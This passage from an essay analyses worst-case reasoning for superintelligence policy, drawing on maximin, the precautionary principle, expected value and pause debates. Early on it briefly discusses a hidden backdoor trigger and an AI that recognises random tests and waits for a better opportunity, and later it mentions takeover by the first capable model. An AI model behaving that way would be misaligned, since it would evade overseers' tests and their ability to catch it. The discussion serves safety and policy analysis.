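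This is a good reason to plan for the worst once an AI is misaligned, but it doesn't show that training will produce a misaligned AI. Yao uses a set of theorems to argue that it will, but several of them don't support that conclusion.

According to one proof, checking whether an AI is safe is *coNP-complete*, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, where *m* is the number of yes-or-no inputs. Yao expects society to demand an error rate of one in a billion and says that this is too strict to check for any sufficiently complex system. But 2⁻³⁰ is less than one in a billion, so the proof doesn't cover that standard for systems with 30 or more inputs, and the gap widens as systems become more complex. About three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate was below one in a billion.

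According to another theorem, safe systems make up exactly 0% of all possible systems, so training can never find them. Yet when Yao generated 50,000 simple systems at random, about 186 (0.372%) met the paper's safety threshold. Safe systems were rare in this experiment but did exist, and developers don't choose their systems at random. To extend the theorem from perfect safety to near-perfect safety, the proof treats systems that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a stricter one. This is backwards, because every system that meets the stricter standard also meets the loose one, but some systems meet only the loose one.

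Yao also describes a hidden trigger that no safety method could remove and no inspector could find without breaking strong encryption. But as defined in the proof, the trigger causes a catastrophe on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose it 99.9% of the time.

Random tests are much less reassuring if an AI can recognise them and wait for a better opportunity. Yao's point about misaligned AI therefore holds even though these proofs fail, but it is no stronger than the separate evidence that AI will be misaligned.

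### How much caution costs

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, show mathematically what happens when an agent plans for more and more bad possibilities. Their agent has many models of how the world might work and gives each a probability. It takes the most probable models, one after another, until their total probability exceeds a number β between 0 and 1. Then it chooses the policy π whose value *V* is highest in the worst of those models:

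π = argmax over policies of [ min over the chosen models of *V* ].

Suppose the agent runs a chemical plant and has three models. In the first, a new process is safe; in the second, it is inefficient; and in the third, it blows up the plant. The values below are invented:

| | Safe (90%) | Inefficient (8%) | Explosive (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New process | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Small change | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
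| Usual process | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If β is 0.8, the agent considers only the first model and adopts the new process. If β is 0.95, it considers the first two and makes the small change, which is worth at least 0.6 in both. If β is 0.99, it considers all three and keeps the usual process. As β approaches 1, the agent comes closer to following maximin over every world it can imagine.

In this example, the most cautious agent gives up 40% of the new process's expected value of about 0.83 to avoid a 2% chance of an explosion. This is probably too cautious if 0 stands for a bad day at the plant. But if it stands for the death of everyone nearby, the agent is right to be careful, because 0 is too high a value for that outcome.

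Cohen and Hutter also give the agent a mentor, such as a human expert. The agent hands over control when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero. Over time it needs the mentor less and less, and eventually it does at least as well as the mentor would. Their main safety theorem says that, for a very broad class of events, the probability that the agent never causes an event that hasn't happened before is at least

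1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*).

Here *w* is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model of the world, and *c* compares *w* with the probability of a second model, which is identical except that all reward ends forever once the event happens. As long as the agent takes the second model into account, it has no reason to cause the event. The designers don't have to describe the catastrophe in advance or even think of it.

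The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If *w* is 0.001 and *c* is 0.01, the agent needs a β of 0.9999999 for the theorem to guarantee 99% safety, and a β of 0.99 gives no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long period under the mentor's control could raise *w* and so lower the β required.

Another drawback is that the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent cautious enough never to cause the first engineered pandemic might also never find the first cure for a disease. The full version of the agent can't run on a real computer because it has to consider too many models. The agent is guaranteed to match its mentor only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes, and the mentor has to be trustworthy. Cohen and Hutter also cite an earlier experiment in which the most extreme kind of pessimism did an agent more harm than good.

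### From design to public policy

Even in computer security, people don't assume an opponent with unlimited powers. Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues say in *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* that designers must start from a realistic assessment of what an attacker can do. Yudkowsky's security expert also accepts that a company can fix bugs as they appear if its software can't destroy anything important.

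Schneier (2010), who did much to popularise the security mindset, rejects worst-case thinking in public policy. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, he complains that it covers only half of the costs and benefits, and that it can support any position or its opposite. For example, people could oppose a nuclear power plant because it might melt down, or support it because without it the country might run short of electricity and collapse into anarchy. Dylan Evans (2012), in *Nightmare Scenario*, makes a similar complaint about the "1% doctrine" attributed to Dick Cheney, then US vice president, under which a government treats a 1% chance of a terrible attack as a certainty. He calls the doctrine one of the clearest examples of worst-case thinking.

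Schneier's position is consistent. A cryptographer who wrongly assumes that someone is listening wastes a little computing time. If she can't make the code secure, she can tell people not to use it, and they can send the message some other way. A government that wrongly assumes the worst about superintelligence might delay medicines that would have saved millions of people who had no say in the decision. The government also has no trusted mentor to take over when every option has a terrible worst case. Supporters of a worst-case rule for governments have to show that the worst outcome of building superintelligence is worse than the worst outcome of holding back.

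## The case for worst-case reasoning in policy

The usual starting point for defending a worst-case rule is the work of John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society before they knew whether they would be rich or poor in it. He thought they should use maximin, and so choose the principles under which the worst-off would do best. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out the three conditions that Rawls thought made the rule reasonable:

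1. The chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
2. The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The rejected options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions held fully. For example, a stranger might offer a bet to a retired teacher with a good pension. If she wins, she can afford a slightly nicer car, and if she loses, she loses her home. The stranger won't tell her the odds. She has strong reason to refuse. If she needed the money for an operation, she would care much more about winning, so the second condition would fail and refusing would no longer be the obvious choice.

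In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to build a precautionary principle for governments. In his example, you must choose between two options without knowing the odds. If you choose A, someone will either give you $100 or shoot you. If you choose B, you will get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B, and most people would agree, because an extra $50 matters little to them and a bullet could kill them. But if they knew that the chance of a bullet was one in ten million, and that B almost always led to the slap, they might prefer A.

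Gardiner adds a fourth condition, that the threat must be realistic. Otherwise a government would have to guard against any imaginable threat, including an invasion from another galaxy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he regards buying insurance as an everyday example of his rule. He also applied it to climate change and genetically modified crops. Sunstein thinks the crop example is now badly out of date, so a threat can seem to meet the conditions and later turn out not to. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes the whole approach, arguing that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's rule does.

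### Whether anyone knows the probability

Rawls's first condition describes *Knightian uncertainty*, in which people know the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. The economist Frank Knight distinguished it from ordinary risk in 1921. A roulette player faces ordinary risk because she can work out her chances from the wheel. Sunstein contrasts this with drawing a ball from an urn of 250 blue and green balls without being told how many there are of each. You win $1,000 if you draw blue and lose $1,000 if you draw green.

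The spread of expert estimates suggests that superintelligence is more like the urn. LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%, MIRI's leaders put it above 90%, and Hinton has given both 10% and more than 50%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%.

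Some of the spread comes from different definitions, since Amodei's figure could include catastrophes that humanity survives. But definitions can't explain all of it, because the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 answered the same question and still disagreed widely. Their answers are also three years old, a long time in such a fast-moving field.

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can't base the probability on past cases, the way insurers do for house fires, because nobody has ever built a superintelligence. Nor can they calculate it from a well-tested theory, the way astronomers do for an asteroid impact, because there is no such theory of AI. That leaves expert judgement, and nobody can check how good experts are at predicting human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also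 think a government needs reasons that citizens can reasonably accept before it restricts their freedom, and that an unreliable estimate doesn't meet that standard.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument undermines low estimates as much as high ones, so a minister who can't use 10% to justify a pause can't use 0.01% to justify carrying on. If they are right that the estimates are unreliable, Rawls's first condition holds, which is part of the case for maximin. They prefer policies that help whatever the risk is, such as better defences against attack. A government can adopt those without estimating the risk, but it still has to choose between letting companies build superintelligence and stopping them.

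But the first condition may hold only in part. Sunstein describes *bounded uncertainty*, in which people know only that a probability lies within some range. Someone might have no idea whether the risk from superintelligence is nearer 2% or 60% and still be sure that it is above one in a million. That is more than Rawls's choosers know, and a planner would be foolish to ignore it.

### Whether to wait for better answers

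Geoffrey Irving (2026), former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and now chief scientist at Resolution, a research nonprofit, argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, that waiting for more certainty won't work for superintelligence. In other areas of policy, uncertainty is often a reason to wait. American regulators, for example, long worked under guidance that suggested delaying decisions until further study had produced enough data, though it also warned that delay has drawbacks.

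Irving puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50%. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, and says it reflects how many of the most basic disputes about AI remain open. He doesn't expect anyone to settle them before it is too late to change course. He thinks what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and that the time to pause is now.

Irving's estimate of 50% takes into account what AI could do, what it would aim for and how people would respond. He doesn't simply assume that outcomes are equally likely when nobody knows which will happen. Sunstein rightly calls that assumption arbitrary, because the probabilities it gives depend on how the outcomes are listed. Someone who listed extinction, permanent loss of power and a good future separately would give each a third. Irving's argument for a pause depends on his claim that the disputes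 will stay open while companies keep building AI, not on the exact figure.

There is some evidence that discussion won't bring experts to agreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones to find the sources of disagreement. The two sides disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, differ on how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. The paper also cites an earlier project in which small groups of opposing experts spent months in structured discussion and came little closer to agreement. Evidence can settle disputes about causes and forecasts, unlike disputes about values,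 but Irving worries that it will come too late.

### Whether the worst outcome is intolerable and realistic

Rawls's third condition is the easiest to meet. LeCun and Yampolskiy are near opposite extremes of expert opinion on AI risk, yet both regard human extinction as unacceptable. The case of humans permanently losing power is a little less clear. Some people might find a comfortable life under AI guardianship bearable, but anyone who objected to it could not escape it.

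Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic is more contested. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Resnik's proposal for judging whether a threat is plausible without estimating its probability, using tests such as whether it fits with what scientists know and whether anything like it has happened before. Superintelligence does moderately well on such tests. Computers have far surpassed people at chess and Go, and in 2023 hundreds of prominent people, including Hinton and Bengio, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But no machine has taken power from a human society, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. Someone who agrees with them can reject the threat as unrealistic, and then Gardiner's rule doesn't apply.

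For maximin to apply, the worst outcome of the safe option must also be acceptable. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that its proposed halt would give up useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some routes to authoritarian rule. It argues that the current path carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, as well as the risk of extinction. Still, if a government can't rule out that its own pause would lead to tyranny, its minimum is less secure than the one Rawls had in mind.

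### Whether people could do without the gains

The second condition is the hardest to meet, because most people care about the gains that supporters of superintelligence hope for, such as curing diseases and ending poverty. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety.

The condition could be rescued by reading it as a claim that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them, as the economist Jonathan Aldred suggests in a view summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People could then value the gains highly and still refuse to gamble for them. Parents might turn down any sum of money for a bet that could kill their child. But the same parents will drive the child to the seaside for a pleasant afternoon, because they treat the risk of a fatal accident as too small to worry about. Aldred's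 reading therefore needs a threshold below which people may ignore even the worst outcomes, and it is hard to set one without estimating probabilities.

Living standards might also keep rising during a pause. In an interview with the podcast host Tom Reed, Irving says that society is far from making full use of existing AI and could spend years learning to use it better, even if companies trained no new models. He calls this a "product overhang", and because of it he is relatively unconcerned that a pause would halt economic growth. If he is right, the secure minimum is a world that keeps getting richer, and people would have less reason to gamble for more. But some gains, such as a cure for ageing, may be possible only with superintelligence.

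A pause may only postpone such gains. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, thinks people worry too much about stopping AI for too long. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that the stakes of regulating too much are tiny compared with those of regulating too little. She also thinks a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to leave it stopped for an extremely long time, because nobody would forget about something so valuable. She compares the worriers to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. But a delay is as bad as a ban for some people, such as a patient who has two years to live and needs a cure that a pause puts off for ten.

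### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the choice of rule. Suppose that building superintelligence is worth +100 if it goes well and −1,000 if it ends in catastrophe, which has probability *p*. A pause is worth +5 for certain. Then

expected value of proceeding = 100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* = 100 − 1,100*p*.

The expected value of proceeding is less than 5 when *p* is above 95/1,100, or about 8.6%. A planner who maximizes expected value will pause above that figure and proceed below it. A planner who follows maximin will pause whenever *p* is above zero, because −1,000 is worse than +5 however unlikely it is.

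| Estimate of *p* | Expected value of proceeding | Choice by expected value | Choice by maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (LeCun's upper limit) | 99.89 | Proceed | Pause |
| 5% (median researcher) | 45 | Proceed | Pause |
| 10% (Hinton's lower figure) | −10 | Pause | Pause |
| 20% (Bengio) | −120 | Pause | Pause |
| 50% (Irving) | −450 | Pause | Pause |

With these values, Hinton, Bengio and Irving's estimates of *p* are high enough to justify a pause without maximin. Maximin changes the decision only for people with low estimates, and it looks absurd when those estimates are very low. If *p* were one in a billion, a planner who followed maximin would give up 95 points to avoid an expected loss of about a millionth of a point.

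The values assigned to the outcomes matter as much as their probabilities. If catastrophe is worth −10,000, perhaps because it also prevents all future generations from existing, the threshold falls from 8.6% to about 0.9%. If the pause is worth +50, because people can do so much with the AI they already have, the threshold falls to about 4.5%, just below the median researcher's estimate.

Sunstein suggests *breakeven analysis* when uncertainty is bounded. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, an agency can adopt it without a more precise estimate, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This doesn't settle whether to proceed with superintelligence, because experts' estimates of *p* fall on both sides of 8.6%. A cautious planner could instead use the highest credible estimate and pause if it was above 8.6%. This rule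 is less extreme than maximin, because she would proceed once research had brought every credible estimate below the threshold.

She could also compare regrets, which requires no probabilities. If she pauses when superintelligence would have gone well, she misses out on 95 points. If she proceeds and catastrophe follows, she ends up 1,005 points worse off than if she had paused. *Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, so here it favours pausing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some writers prefer it to maximin as a precautionary rule because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo. Here it would favour proceeding if success were worth more than 1,010 points.

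All these calculations assume a pause is safe. Suppose it has a 1% chance of ending in the same catastrophe, because someone might carry on in secret. The threshold for expected value then rises only slightly, to just over 9.5%. But maximin no longer gives a reason to pause, because −1,000 is now the worst outcome of both options.

### How unlikely a disaster must be before people can ignore it

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the milder rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Calculating expected value leads to the same rule. A family that ignores a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100 loses ten cents on average. If the possible loss is $1 million, the chance must be one in ten million for the average loss to stay at ten cents.

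Price takes his standard for AI from commercial aviation. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every ten million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper bound on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the whole species. The median researcher's estimate of 5% is half a million times as high. Even LeCun's upper limit of 0.01% is a thousand times as high.

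Price concludes that people who dismiss the risk have to meet a much higher standard of proof than people who take it seriously. Suppose a sceptic is 99% sure that superintelligence would be harmless, but accepts that if she is wrong the risk is 5%. Her overall estimate of the risk is then 0.05%, which is 5,000 times his limit. Criminal courts and emergency rooms also set the burden of proof by asking which mistake would be worse. Courts would rather free some guilty people than convict an innocent one, and emergency rooms admit many patients with harmless chest pain to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack.

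Price also recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers' estimate was much closer. Price admits that the comparison with AI is imperfect, because the engineers who gave the warning had designed the rockets themselves, whereas leading AI scientists disagree about a machine that nobody has built.

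The rule is more useful for deciding what deserves attention than for deciding what to allow. Nobody could show that nuclear deterrence, or a long pause in AI development, has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of ending in catastrophe. If every option fails the test, planners still have to compare them.

### Taking risks for other people

People may gamble with their own savings in ways they wouldn't with a friend's. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, bases a case for cautious policy on this difference. She starts from the observation that two reasonable people can agree about the value and probability of every outcome and still choose differently, because one of them gives more weight to the bad outcomes. For a gamble with two outcomes, her formula comes to

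value = worse outcome + *r*(*q*) × (better outcome − worse outcome),

where *q* is the probability of the better outcome. If *r*(*q*) equals *q*, the result is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person uses a smaller weight, such as *q*².

Someone who decides for others often doesn't know how cautious those people are. Buchak thinks the decision-maker should then assume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be, and take only the risks that none of them could reasonably reject. Buchak tentatively puts the limit of reasonable caution near the point where someone cares five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. A weight of *q*²·⁵ comes close to this. Maximin exceeds this limit because it gives weight only to the worst outcome.

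In the worked example, *q* is 1 − *p*, so proceeding is worth −1,000 + 1,100 × (1 − *p*)²·⁵. Pausing is worth more once *p* is above about 3.5%. At the median researcher's 5%, a planner who went by expected value would proceed, but one who followed Buchak would pause. At LeCun's 0.01%, both would proceed.

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes. People may lack probabilities, or they may give bad outcomes extra weight. She thinks extra weight is the better foundation for a precautionary principle. It is also more durable for a policy on superintelligence, because it would still support caution if researchers found reliable probabilities.

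Buchak illustrates her principle with a driver who discovers that her car's back seat belts don't work. The driver would need her passengers' permission to drive them without working belts, but not to fix the belts first and arrive late. Buchak thinks this holds even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk, though she admits she can't explain why caution should be the default.

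The principle fits climate change better than superintelligence. In Buchak's climate example, the people most at risk haven't been born yet, so nobody can ask them how much risk they would accept. Superintelligence could kill people who are alive now, and governments can ask them. Some of them could also die if a pause delayed cures, so pausing may not be the cautious choice.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of when a government may restrict people's freedom resembles Buchak's principle, but it protects people from restrictions rather than risks. A citizen could reasonably refuse to let a company gamble with her life, and her sick neighbour could reasonably refuse to let the government delay his treatment, so no policy will satisfy them both. She has the stronger complaint if the gamble has a 5% chance of killing everyone, including him, but he has the stronger complaint if the chance is one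 in a billion.

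## Objections to making the worst case the baseline for planning

Worst-case rules often lead to standoffs because every option has a worst case, including a pause in AI development. For example, someone who fears extinction and someone who needs a cure that AI might help find can each accuse the other of recklessness.

### When every option could end in disaster

In the previous section's worked example, maximin favoured a pause only as long as the pause was safe. If a secret project or a nuclear war over the ban could also end in catastrophe, the worst outcome of pausing changes from +5 to −1,000:

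| | If it goes well | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Build superintelligence | +100 | −1,000 |
| Pause | +5 | −1,000 |

Maximin now rates the two options equally. One tie-breaking rule, *leximin*, compares the next-worst outcomes and favours building. Yet if building has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe and pausing has a 1% chance, the expected value is −120 for building and about −5 for pausing. The main reason to pause is that it makes catastrophe less likely, and a planner who ignores probabilities can't use that reason.

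Sunstein thinks maximin can mislead regulators, even when the worst outcomes differ, if a precaution is very costly, rules out huge benefits or "miracles", or creates uncertain risks of its own. Suppose that allowing a new technology, compared with banning it, would bring anything from a loss of $10 million to a gain of $2 billion a year. Maximin favours the ban because it avoids the possible loss, although a government could easily absorb that loss. In such cases Sunstein would consider the opposite rule, *maximax*, which favours the option with the best possible outcome.

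Following maximin can also use up a budget. Sunstein imagines a society facing some hazards that might be catastrophic, at unknown odds, and others that are merely very bad but as much as 90% likely. If the society spends its whole budget on preventing one possible catastrophe, it can do nothing about the hazards that are very likely to happen.

Sunstein's alternative is to ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. For superintelligence, the first answer favours caution, because extinction is far worse than nearly anything else that could happen. The second question is harder, because superintelligence might bring the kind of miracle Sunstein has in mind, and avoiding the worst case could mean losing it.

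Sunstein's breakeven analysis can show that a regulation is worth its cost, but it can also show that a ban is a mistake. If a technology costs society $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, the benefits exceed the costs whatever the odds. But the method fails when the ranges overlap, as they do for superintelligence. Sunstein gives the example of a technology whose costs might be anything from zero to $900 billion, or even human extinction, and whose benefits might be anything from zero to $2 trillion.

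Sunstein concludes that no simple rule works in the hardest cases. But he considers strong protective measures reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. AI is one of his examples. "If we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it," he writes. This is a large concession from a critic of maximin, though he offers it as a judgement and doesn't derive it from any theory.

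### Tiny chances of enormous harm

In a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed stranger demands your money and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if you refuse. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he can do it. If he threatens a quadrillion people, the expected toll of refusing is 1,000 deaths, so paying him seems to have the higher expected value. If you still refuse, he can threaten more people. A follower of maximin is even more vulnerable, because she would pay however small the chance that he could carry out the threat.

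The name refers to Blaise Pascal, who argued that the chance of an infinite reward in heaven made it wise to live as a believer. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, the philosopher Munthe (2019) asks why people who give priority to existential risks don't also go to mass, in case there is a hell. Olle Häggström, who writes about such risks, had replied that religions disagree about how to avoid hell, so fear of hell doesn't favour any one of them, and that the evidence for hell is much weaker than the evidence for existential risks. Munthe answers that people can also imagine many different catastrophes, which call for different precautions, and that any rule about how much evidence is enough will be arbitrary.

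This comparison doesn't work well for superintelligence, because the estimates aren't tiny. The median AI researcher's 5% is fifty billion times as high as one in a trillion, and even LeCun's upper limit of 0.01% is a hundred million times as high. The argument for caution also doesn't depend on counting vast numbers of future people, because a 5% risk already means 400 million expected deaths among people alive today.

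A plausibility threshold like Gardiner's is a sensible repair to maximin because it would let a planner ignore the mugger, but someone has to set it. A planner who accepts LeCun's upper limit can ignore the risk from superintelligence if the threshold is one in a thousand, but not if it is one in a million. Sunstein also points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already made a rough judgement about its probability, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

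### How much precaution is enough

Even if a threat is credible, planners have to decide when to stop studying it. Munthe worries that a threat to all of humanity could always seem to justify more research, because no other use of the money would seem as important. Like a black hole, each such threat would then swallow everything people might have spent on other good causes.

He therefore wants planners to consider what he calls the *price of precaution*, which includes the direct cost of investigating a danger, any risks the investigation creates, and the benefits people have to wait for. If doctors already have a decent treatment for a serious disease, they can spend longer testing a new one. If they have no treatment, much less delay for further tests is acceptable.

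Munthe suggests two ways to limit how much precaution sacrifices. In the first, planners order their options by how much research comes before use, from using a technology immediately to never using it. Once they find an option that is "good enough", less research would be irresponsible and more would be hard to justify. But the standard can't be just a compromise between the available options. If people already live to 300, they have little reason to take risks to reach 400. If every option leaves them dying by 50, none is good enough. Munthe would prefer an absolute standard, but he admits that nobody has worked one out.

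He finds it slightly more promising to set end points and exit points in advance. Without them, he thinks, people are reluctant to start a huge project, and once they start, they keep finding reasons to continue. The end points can be somewhat arbitrary, as long as they work reasonably well.

Ordinary expected value can also provide a limit if research brings diminishing returns. Suppose the risk from superintelligence starts at 8% and halves with each year of safety research, and that each year of delay costs 3 points. With the values in the original worked example, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth 11 points:

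| Year of delay | Risk at the end of the year | Value of the reduction | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 44 | 3 |
| 2 | 2% | 22 | 3 |
| 3 | 1% | 11 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 5.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.25% | 2.75 | 3 |

A planner who maximises expected value would stop after four years, because the expected harm from a fifth would exceed the expected benefit. If the catastrophe were a hundred times as bad, she would stop after eleven. A planner who followed maximin would never stop, because the risk never quite reaches zero.

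Planning for the worst case therefore need not delay superintelligence forever, as long as the harm is finite and research keeps reducing the risk. But planners don't know how fast the risk will fall, which is a good reason to set dates in advance for reviewing the evidence. Bengio and Hinton's proposed prohibition has conditions for ending it but no date, and scientists might never agree that superintelligence is safe. Setting a date to lift the prohibition would be risky too, because companies could simply wait for it. A scheduled review would avoid both problems, though someone would still have to decide what the evidence showed.

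### What counts as one decision

A planner who uses a threshold must also decide which actions to test against it. Precautionary principles are supposed to stop governments from delaying action on risks that are hard to measure. But Thoma (2020), in *Time for Caution*, doubts that they can do this reliably, because serious risks often build up through many small decisions. Vredenburgh applies Thoma's argument to AI.

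Suppose a government will block anything that has at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. A company wants to release a new model, which is slightly more capable than the last one and adds a risk of only 0.3%. The government lets it go ahead. It makes the same decision about the next 39 models, each of which adds the same risk. The chance that at least one of the forty causes a catastrophe is

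1 − 0.997⁴⁰ ≈ 11.3%.

The government would have blocked the forty models if it had considered them together, but none comes close to the threshold on its own. The government might try to keep a running total and stop just before the limit, but Vredenburgh notes that the limit is likely to be vague, so no single additional model will ever seem to cross it.

She doesn't think planners can find a policy that is right at every scale, because the rule gives opposite answers for a single model and for the whole series. A single model may help doctors or improve public services at very little risk, so the rule will probably favour releasing it, but it may favour banning the whole series. The choice of scale will then depend on politics and culture, and she is pessimistic about that because politicians have been short-sighted about climate change.

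Expected value is less vulnerable to this problem because it has no threshold. If each model brings benefits worth 2 points and a 0.3% chance of losing 1,000, its expected loss is 3 points, so a planner would reject the first model alone and all forty together. If each model's benefits were worth 4 points, she would accept them in both cases. This assumes that risks and benefits add up across models, which may not be true if one model's success makes the next harder to refuse.

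Governments that want a threshold could apply it to a whole period instead of a single model. If they allowed a total risk of 1% in a decade, they could approve three models that each carried a 0.3% risk, but not a fourth. Each model's risk would be hard to measure, however. If MIRI is right, nearly all the risk comes from the first model able to take over, and the earlier ones add very little to the total. Regulators would then have to block that first model, and they might not recognise it.

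### Whether precaution is consistent with rational choice

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precautionary principles conflict with other reasonable rules for making decisions. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) explains and strengthens Peterson's two main proofs.

One proof concerns a principle that requires planners to choose the option less likely to cause a catastrophe, and to treat two options as equally acceptable if they are equally likely to cause one. Suppose an island must choose between two nuclear reactors, each with a 1% chance of a meltdown. Reactor A has an 80% chance of producing cheap electricity and a 19% chance of producing expensive electricity. For reactor B, those two chances are reversed. The principle treats the reactors as equally acceptable. But if everything else is equal, it is surely better to make a bad result less likely,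 so the island should choose A. Supporters of precaution can solve this by letting planners use other considerations to choose between equally dangerous options.

The other proof is harder to reject. It uses a milder principle, which rules out an option only if it is substantially more likely than another to cause a catastrophe and the probabilities aren't negligible. This principle conflicts with the idea that people may sometimes accept more danger for a better chance of ordinary benefits. For example, a patient in constant pain might choose an operation with a 2% chance of killing her, even though her chance of dying without it is only 0.5%. Most people would think she is entitled to make that choice.

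Critics thought Peterson had assumed too much. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem objects that his proof requires people to compare outcomes, such as deaths and economic gains, that they may have no common scale for. Daniel Steel argues that any exact figure for how much extra benefit makes up for a given increase in danger would be arbitrary. Stewart shows that the conflict remains without either assumption, as long as a person may choose the substantially more dangerous option in at least one case.

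A supporter of precaution could reply that the patient risks only her own life, and that nobody may make such a trade when the risk is human extinction. That position would be consistent but very strict, because a government could then never accept a substantial increase in the risk of extinction, even to save billions of lives.

Stewart explores using both kinds of reasoning, one after the other. In one version, which draws on the work of the philosopher Isaac Levi, planners first keep every option that has the highest expected value on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities. They then use a more cautious rule, such as maximin, to choose among the remaining options.

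In the original worked example, where a pause was safe, building had the higher expected value if the risk of catastrophe was below about 8.6%. If reasonable estimates run from 5% to 20%, both options pass the first step, and maximin then selects the pause. If they run from one in a billion to 1%, only building passes, so a remote possibility of disaster can't block it. This compromise is attractive, but a single reasonable estimate above 8.6% is enough for a pause, as it was under the earlier rule of using the highest credible estimate, so whoever decides which estimates are reasonable has great power over the result.

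### Imagined futures and present harms

People who plan for an imagined future may start to treat it as inevitable. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) noticed this in debates about nanotechnology. Someone first says that *if* scientists could stop ageing, society would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. Soon they say that anyone who questions research on ageing *is* complicit in murder, although nobody knows whether the research will work. Nordmann thinks such arguments waste people's limited ethical concern.

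Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the social effects of automated systems, similarly complain that much of the debate takes AGI or superintelligence as given and asks only how to align it, when citizens should be deciding what kinds of AI they want. They also criticise calculations that multiply a speculative 1% risk by an almost unlimited number of future people, because no present injustice, such as discrimination by an algorithm or poor conditions for the workers who train AI, can outweigh the result.

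Research on existential risk from AI often neglects the circumstances in which AI develops. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found that hardly any discussed the chips, investment or political conditions that advanced AI would depend on. They argue that forecasts would be more convincing if researchers started from those constraints.

However, Nordmann's objection does not apply to all conditional warnings. He contrasts his examples with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if current warming trends continue, which leads people to ask whether the trends will continue and what they can do about them. Warnings about superintelligence can prompt the same questions. METR measures how fast AI is improving, and companies say they intend to build AI that can do anything a person can. By contrast, the prospects Nordmann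 criticized in 2007, such as immortality, depended on breakthroughs that then seemed possible only in theory.

The charge of treating superintelligence as inevitable also applies to some policies much more than others. A politician who says his country must build it first because someone will build it anyway is treating it as inevitable. Someone who wants to ban it isn't, because a ban makes sense only if people can choose not to build it.

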